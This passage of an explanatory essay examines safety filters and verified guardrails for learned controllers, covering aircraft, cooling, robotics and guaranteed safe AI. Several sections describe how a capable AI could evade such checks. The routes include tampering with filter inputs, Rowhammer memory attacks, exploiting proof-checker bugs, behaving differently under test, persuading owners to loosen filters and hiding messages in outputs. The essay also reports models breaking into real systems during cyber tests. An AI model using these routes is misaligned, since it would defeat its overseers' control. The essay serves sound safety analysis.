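A different filter on the same aircraft faced deliberate attacks, though from a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that blends the pilot's command with a backup command:

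executed command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software simulates this turn to find the remaining safety margin, h, and sets the backup's share of control to λ = e^(−βh). Far inside the safe region, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies almost normally. As h falls to zero at the edge, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. A larger β leaves the pilot in control for longer.

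The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a boundary on the map, and exceed a load limit of 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary. It exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the commanded load, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than in the filter's model.

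Some tests also caused a rapid loss of speed, which the filter had no rule to prevent. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air. They count all 14 tests as successes, but the flights included small, real examples of a wrong model and an incomplete specification. A pilot pushing against known limits tests the filter harder than ordinary flying does, but much less thoroughly than a long automated search for weaknesses would.

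Newer flights have given the learned controllers harder tasks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts of another aircraft over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Neither account reports how often those rules intervened, so the results show more about the agent's ability than about how well the rules work.

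### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Google has used a learned proposer to cool data centres, a slower task that tolerates more error. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that recommend new cooling settings every five minutes. The AI system discards settings with low confidence estimates and settings that break the operators' rules. Software at the data centre then checks the recommendation against its own limits before applying it. If the AI breaks a limit or an operator switches it off, control returns to conventional rules.

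After several months, the system was saving about 30% of cooling energy on average. Gamble and Gao say it operated safely, but they give no figures for rejected recommendations or broken limits. They also restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

A later experiment in two other facilities gives more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, controlled up to 12 settings at a time. Every five minutes their software:

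1. generated 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 rules about the settings themselves;
2. removed those that a neural network predicted would break any of 24 rules about later sensor readings;
3. usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy score, and sometimes tried another to collect data;
4. sent it to the building's own software, which could change it before passing it to the equipment.

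The second step is a learned filter, and the last is a conventional one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent returned control to the building's usual program when no safe action was available.

The researchers alternated daily between the agent and the usual program for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, they found that the agent used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a mixed-use building. It violated limits on sensor readings about as often as the usual program did. Some of its violations occurred because people had set the limits too tightly.

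Facility managers struggled to describe every possible rule violation in advance, though they could easily recognise one when they saw it. Some rules also conflicted and left no permitted action, so the team had to revise them with Trane, which supplied the building-management systems.

Unlike the F-16 pilots, this proposer kept learning with the filter in place, because the researchers retrained it every day on new data. But it acted only every five minutes on alternating days, so it made at most about 13,000 decisions at each site, while reinforcement learning in a simulator can involve millions. The experiment therefore shows that a learner and a filter can work together for a few months, but not what much longer training would produce.

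### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the 2025 study mentioned at the beginning, tested neural networks on two laboratory machines. It ran the network and the safety software on the same computer but isolated them from each other, so a fault or cyberattack on the network's side could not easily disable the safety software.

The first machine was a pendulum that the network had to keep upright. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated an instability index,

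xᵀPx,

where x contains the pendulum's two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that engineers computed in advance. An index below 1 meant that a simple backup controller should be able to recover. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the backup restored its balance.

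To save computing time, the researchers left out the one-step-ahead check that the Simplex proof requires. They relied instead on the recoverable region being larger than their estimate. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest cycle took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. Its filter used laser distance measurements to limit the rover's speed to 1.5 or 1 metres per second near obstacles, and to stop the rover when it came too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the filter triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A person then had to approve a restart.

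The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The filter slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover finished the course without a collision. But they had kept the side safety zones small to avoid constant stops in the narrow corridor, partly because the network normally could not request more than 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, and one successful run does not show that the side zones were large enough for the higher speed.

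### When the protection causes the accident

A filter that can override the pilot can also cause an accident by intervening when nothing is wrong. In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising normally when its computers twice pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) attributes this to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The computers lower the nose when that angle is too large, because the aircraft could stall.

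The aircraft had three units supplying this information, and one produced brief false spikes. The software was designed to ignore a spike by using earlier values for 1.2 seconds. When a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, it treated the false reading as real. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that also lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too large. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that MCAS relied on that one sensor and that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

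Engineers therefore have to show that an intervention is safe when the proposer has done nothing wrong and the sensors are faulty. Using several sensors helps, but the Qantas accident shows that the software combining their readings can also fail.

That accident also shows that a system with a good safety record can still have a dangerous fault. The Australian investigators found no other case of the same fault causing a dive in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard that requires the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. The dangerous pattern of spikes was extremely rare in ordinary use, but a learner that could cause it and gained reward from doing so might find it much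 sooner.

A protection can also be missing when everyone assumes it is there. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

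## Does the protection hold as the proposer becomes more capable?

The best argument for the split is that its central proof assumes nothing about the proposer. In the Simplex architecture, the proof shows that for every recoverable state and every proposal, the next state is also recoverable. This covers proposals from a system far more intelligent than any person. If the proof's assumptions hold, such a system can't drive the car into the wall, and neither can a random number generator. Similarly, a chess program that accepts only legal moves stops even the world's best player from moving a bishop like a knight, but it doesn't stop that player from winning.

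Verified software has also survived attacks by people looking for flaws, which is better evidence on this point than the F-16's record with ordinary pilots. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a US military research programme in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert teams.

Testing gives weaker assurance as the proposer improves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a system might recognise a test from features of its inputs and behave differently in use. A proof that covers every proposal also covers the ones a proposer would hold back during a test.

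### Which assumptions depend on capability

A car's brakes work equally well whoever is driving, but several other assumptions become harder to satisfy as the proposer improves.

A more capable proposer can find more plans, including more that closely resemble a forbidden plan but that the specification still allows. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Dalrymple and colleagues explain it with Goodhart's law, by which a measurable proxy for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it. The specification therefore has to be more complete and accurate for a more capable proposer.

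*An accurate model.* Suppose engineers believe their model is wrong on at most one step in 10,000. A proof about 1,000 steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give this calculation in general form. It is valid only if the error rate applies to the steps the proposer actually chooses. If engineers measured the rate with a weaker proposer, and a stronger one favours steps on which the model is wrong ten times as often, the guarantee falls to about 37%. Powerful AI will probably create new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will change.

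The protection depends on accurate inputs to the filter. The car's network cannot alter the distance sensor, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to edit a file that the filter reads. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so that they can no longer authenticate their data. This would protect a camera's recording, but it wouldn't help if someone held a photograph in front of the lens.

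The protection depends on the proposer having no way to affect the world except through the executor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In one method, Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip. The program changes that data without issuing a write command, so a filter that checks only write commands would miss the attack.

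The checking software may also have flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike in bugs found in the programs that check Lean proofs. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that is itself formally verified.

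The proof for a filter does not cover the filter's owners, who can loosen it or switch it off. A capable proposer that communicates with them may be able to persuade them to do so, even if every message it sends passes the filter.

Even leading advocates set an upper limit on the protection. In Ammann's earlier post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the intended range starts with systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology or copy themselves to other computers. It stops short of systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone, since these might find a way around the protection that no existing model of the hardware includes.

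### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the split to systems within this range. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the outputs or the AI itself against the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous, as these examples from their scales show.

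| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few kinds of harm | A complete account of what people want in every situation |
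| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would eventually cover every input | A proof short enough for people to read |

The braking program is a small example of this approach, with a world model that covers one car and one wall. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the approach to tasks such as managing data centres and running household robots.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the necessary world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal bugs, but the check did not cover the physical landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still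 leave about 80% of the risk.

Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and must never produce a dangerous virus. In 2022, a leading simulation of a deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. Predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

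Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. To rule out infection, it is enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, which means testing each one against the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests an even simpler rule that would let the machine make only sequences a biosafety board has approved.

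Both replies avoid simulating a body by answering a narrower question. Ammann's test covers viral infection, but Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells. Omohundro's rule needs no biological model, but the board would have to approve every new medicine before the machine could make it.

### Models of people and societies

To avoid predicting people's choices, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything people might do and the verifier check every case. For example, a model might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The pedestrian will be within 6 metres of the starting point for the next three seconds, so a car that stays out of that circle during that time will not hit them.

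This works much less well for an email. If the model assumes the reader could respond in any way, some of the possible responses will be harmful, and the filter must block every email. To let any through, the engineers would have to rule out some responses, and psychology has no laws reliable enough for that. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticised the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative.

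Ammann partly agrees and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains, where individual differences tend to average out. But averages are predictable only while people act fairly independently. If one AI system advised millions of households on when to charge their cars, a change in its advice could shift demand across the whole grid.

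Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so an adequate world model must be possible. However, the proposer needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the filter's model has to be right about every plan it passes. The proposer's predictions may also come from a neural network that nobody can audit.

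The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says the £18 million set aside for the team went instead to tools for modelling, specification and proof. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can describe the system they are protecting much more completely than they can describe a society.

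### Separating planning, choosing and acting

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes a different division for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several AI systems produce competing plans, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a limited task, budget and schedule. The planners cannot act on their own plans, and most plans are never used.

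Drexler divides the roles but does not limit how capable the systems in them can be, so a very capable model could fill any or all of them. The critics are learned filters, and the protection depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose five critics each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one harmful plan in 100,000. But if they learned from similar data and one harmful plan in 50 fools all of them for the same reason, those plans will get through no matter how many critics of the same kind are added.

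One reader of Drexler's post also objected that human decisions would make the system too slow to compete with a dangerous AI. Another replied that software could do the evaluation, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the usual hardware cost. That would solve the speed problem by removing people from most decisions. A comment on another copy of *The Open Agency Model* points out that a system can drift towards bad outcomes even if all its parts are well behaved, as a company of decent people sometimes does.

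A verified filter could still check each step before the agents carry it out. This would give some protection against mistakes that all the critics share, but only for harms that engineers have specified.

### Proofs are becoming easier to produce

Verification used to require so much expert labour that engineers could apply it only to fairly small systems. AI has changed this quickly. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein had compiled all 175,187 files and run two separate checking programs on the proof without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

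Proof length is therefore much less of an obstacle than when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper. The progress helps most with proofs that engineers can finish before a system goes into use. A filter that needs a new proof for each proposal still has to meet its deadline, which is a tenth of a second for the braking program. The Riemann hypothesis also required no model of the physical world. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification.

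A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked for this. They used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. But a program can only compare one formal statement with another, so experts had to read the Mathlib version and judge whether it meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

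Small details of such a statement can matter. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function inside a particular strip lie on the strip's centre line. Alpöge also proved a version for a family of related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous web page, shows that this version must exclude the strip's left edge, because some of these functions have zeros there. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false, so nobody could prove it. Narrowing the strip by mistake would be harder to notice, because the resulting statement would still be true and might be easier to prove, even though it would no longer be the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, a proof about a safety specification can succeed even though the specification omits a harm.

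Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an email to be harmless. AI can help people write specifications, for example by finding cases on which two drafts disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If one draft of the airline's refund rule allows $100 for a delay and another allows $50, a program can find the difference, but someone at the airline has to decide which draft is right. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating AI models as assistants for this work and checking the models' drafts against the original requirements and the system's observed behaviour. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine more carefully.

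### Why useful agents get looser filters

The number of actions a filter permits roughly measures how much it leaves to the proposer. If a filter allows M actions, choosing one conveys log₂ M bits. The cautious heater filter with twenty tested settings leaves the controller about 4.3 bits per decision. The filter that checks only the 15-kilowatt limit permits 58,158 settings, or about 15.8 bits. An email of 1,000 characters contains roughly 1,000 bits, even at one bit per character.

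Giving the proposer more choice makes checking harder, though it doesn't always add danger. Engineers can test twenty heater settings over a whole winter, but for emails they can only write general rules. An agent that negotiates contracts or runs a research project needs this wider choice to be useful. The filter may still block a few named harms with certainty, but the proposer makes most of the important decisions.

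Ammann describes the opposite extreme, in which software verifies that an answer is the only correct one. The proposer can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit and leaves no room for a hidden message. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this condition. A reply to a customer, for instance, can take many acceptable forms. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits the proposer can convey.

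Better knowledge can sometimes widen the permitted set without weakening the check, as when tests of the icy ramp narrowed the range of possible risks. But authority shifts to the proposer when people give it new tasks faster than they can model and specify them.

A better proposer can also make its filter look worse. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful proposals and 1% of harmless ones. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, half of the proposals it blocks are harmless. If the proposer improves until only one proposal in 100,000 is harmful, about 999 of every 1,000 blocked proposals are harmless, even though the filter is as accurate as before. The remaining harmful proposals may be the most serious ones, but users mostly see the filter block good work.

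False alarms also do more harm as the proposer becomes more capable, because the plans they block may be more useful. The theorem about training behind a perfect filter is of little help here, since real filters also block safe actions. Hatfield-Dodds argues that formally verified tools would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. If so, companies that accept strict filters may lose business to companies that don't.

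Ammann answers that many AI systems could share the same world model and specification, which would spread the cost, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work. It is still unknown whether this would be cheap enough. One original aim of ARIA's programme was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified filters. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient instead.
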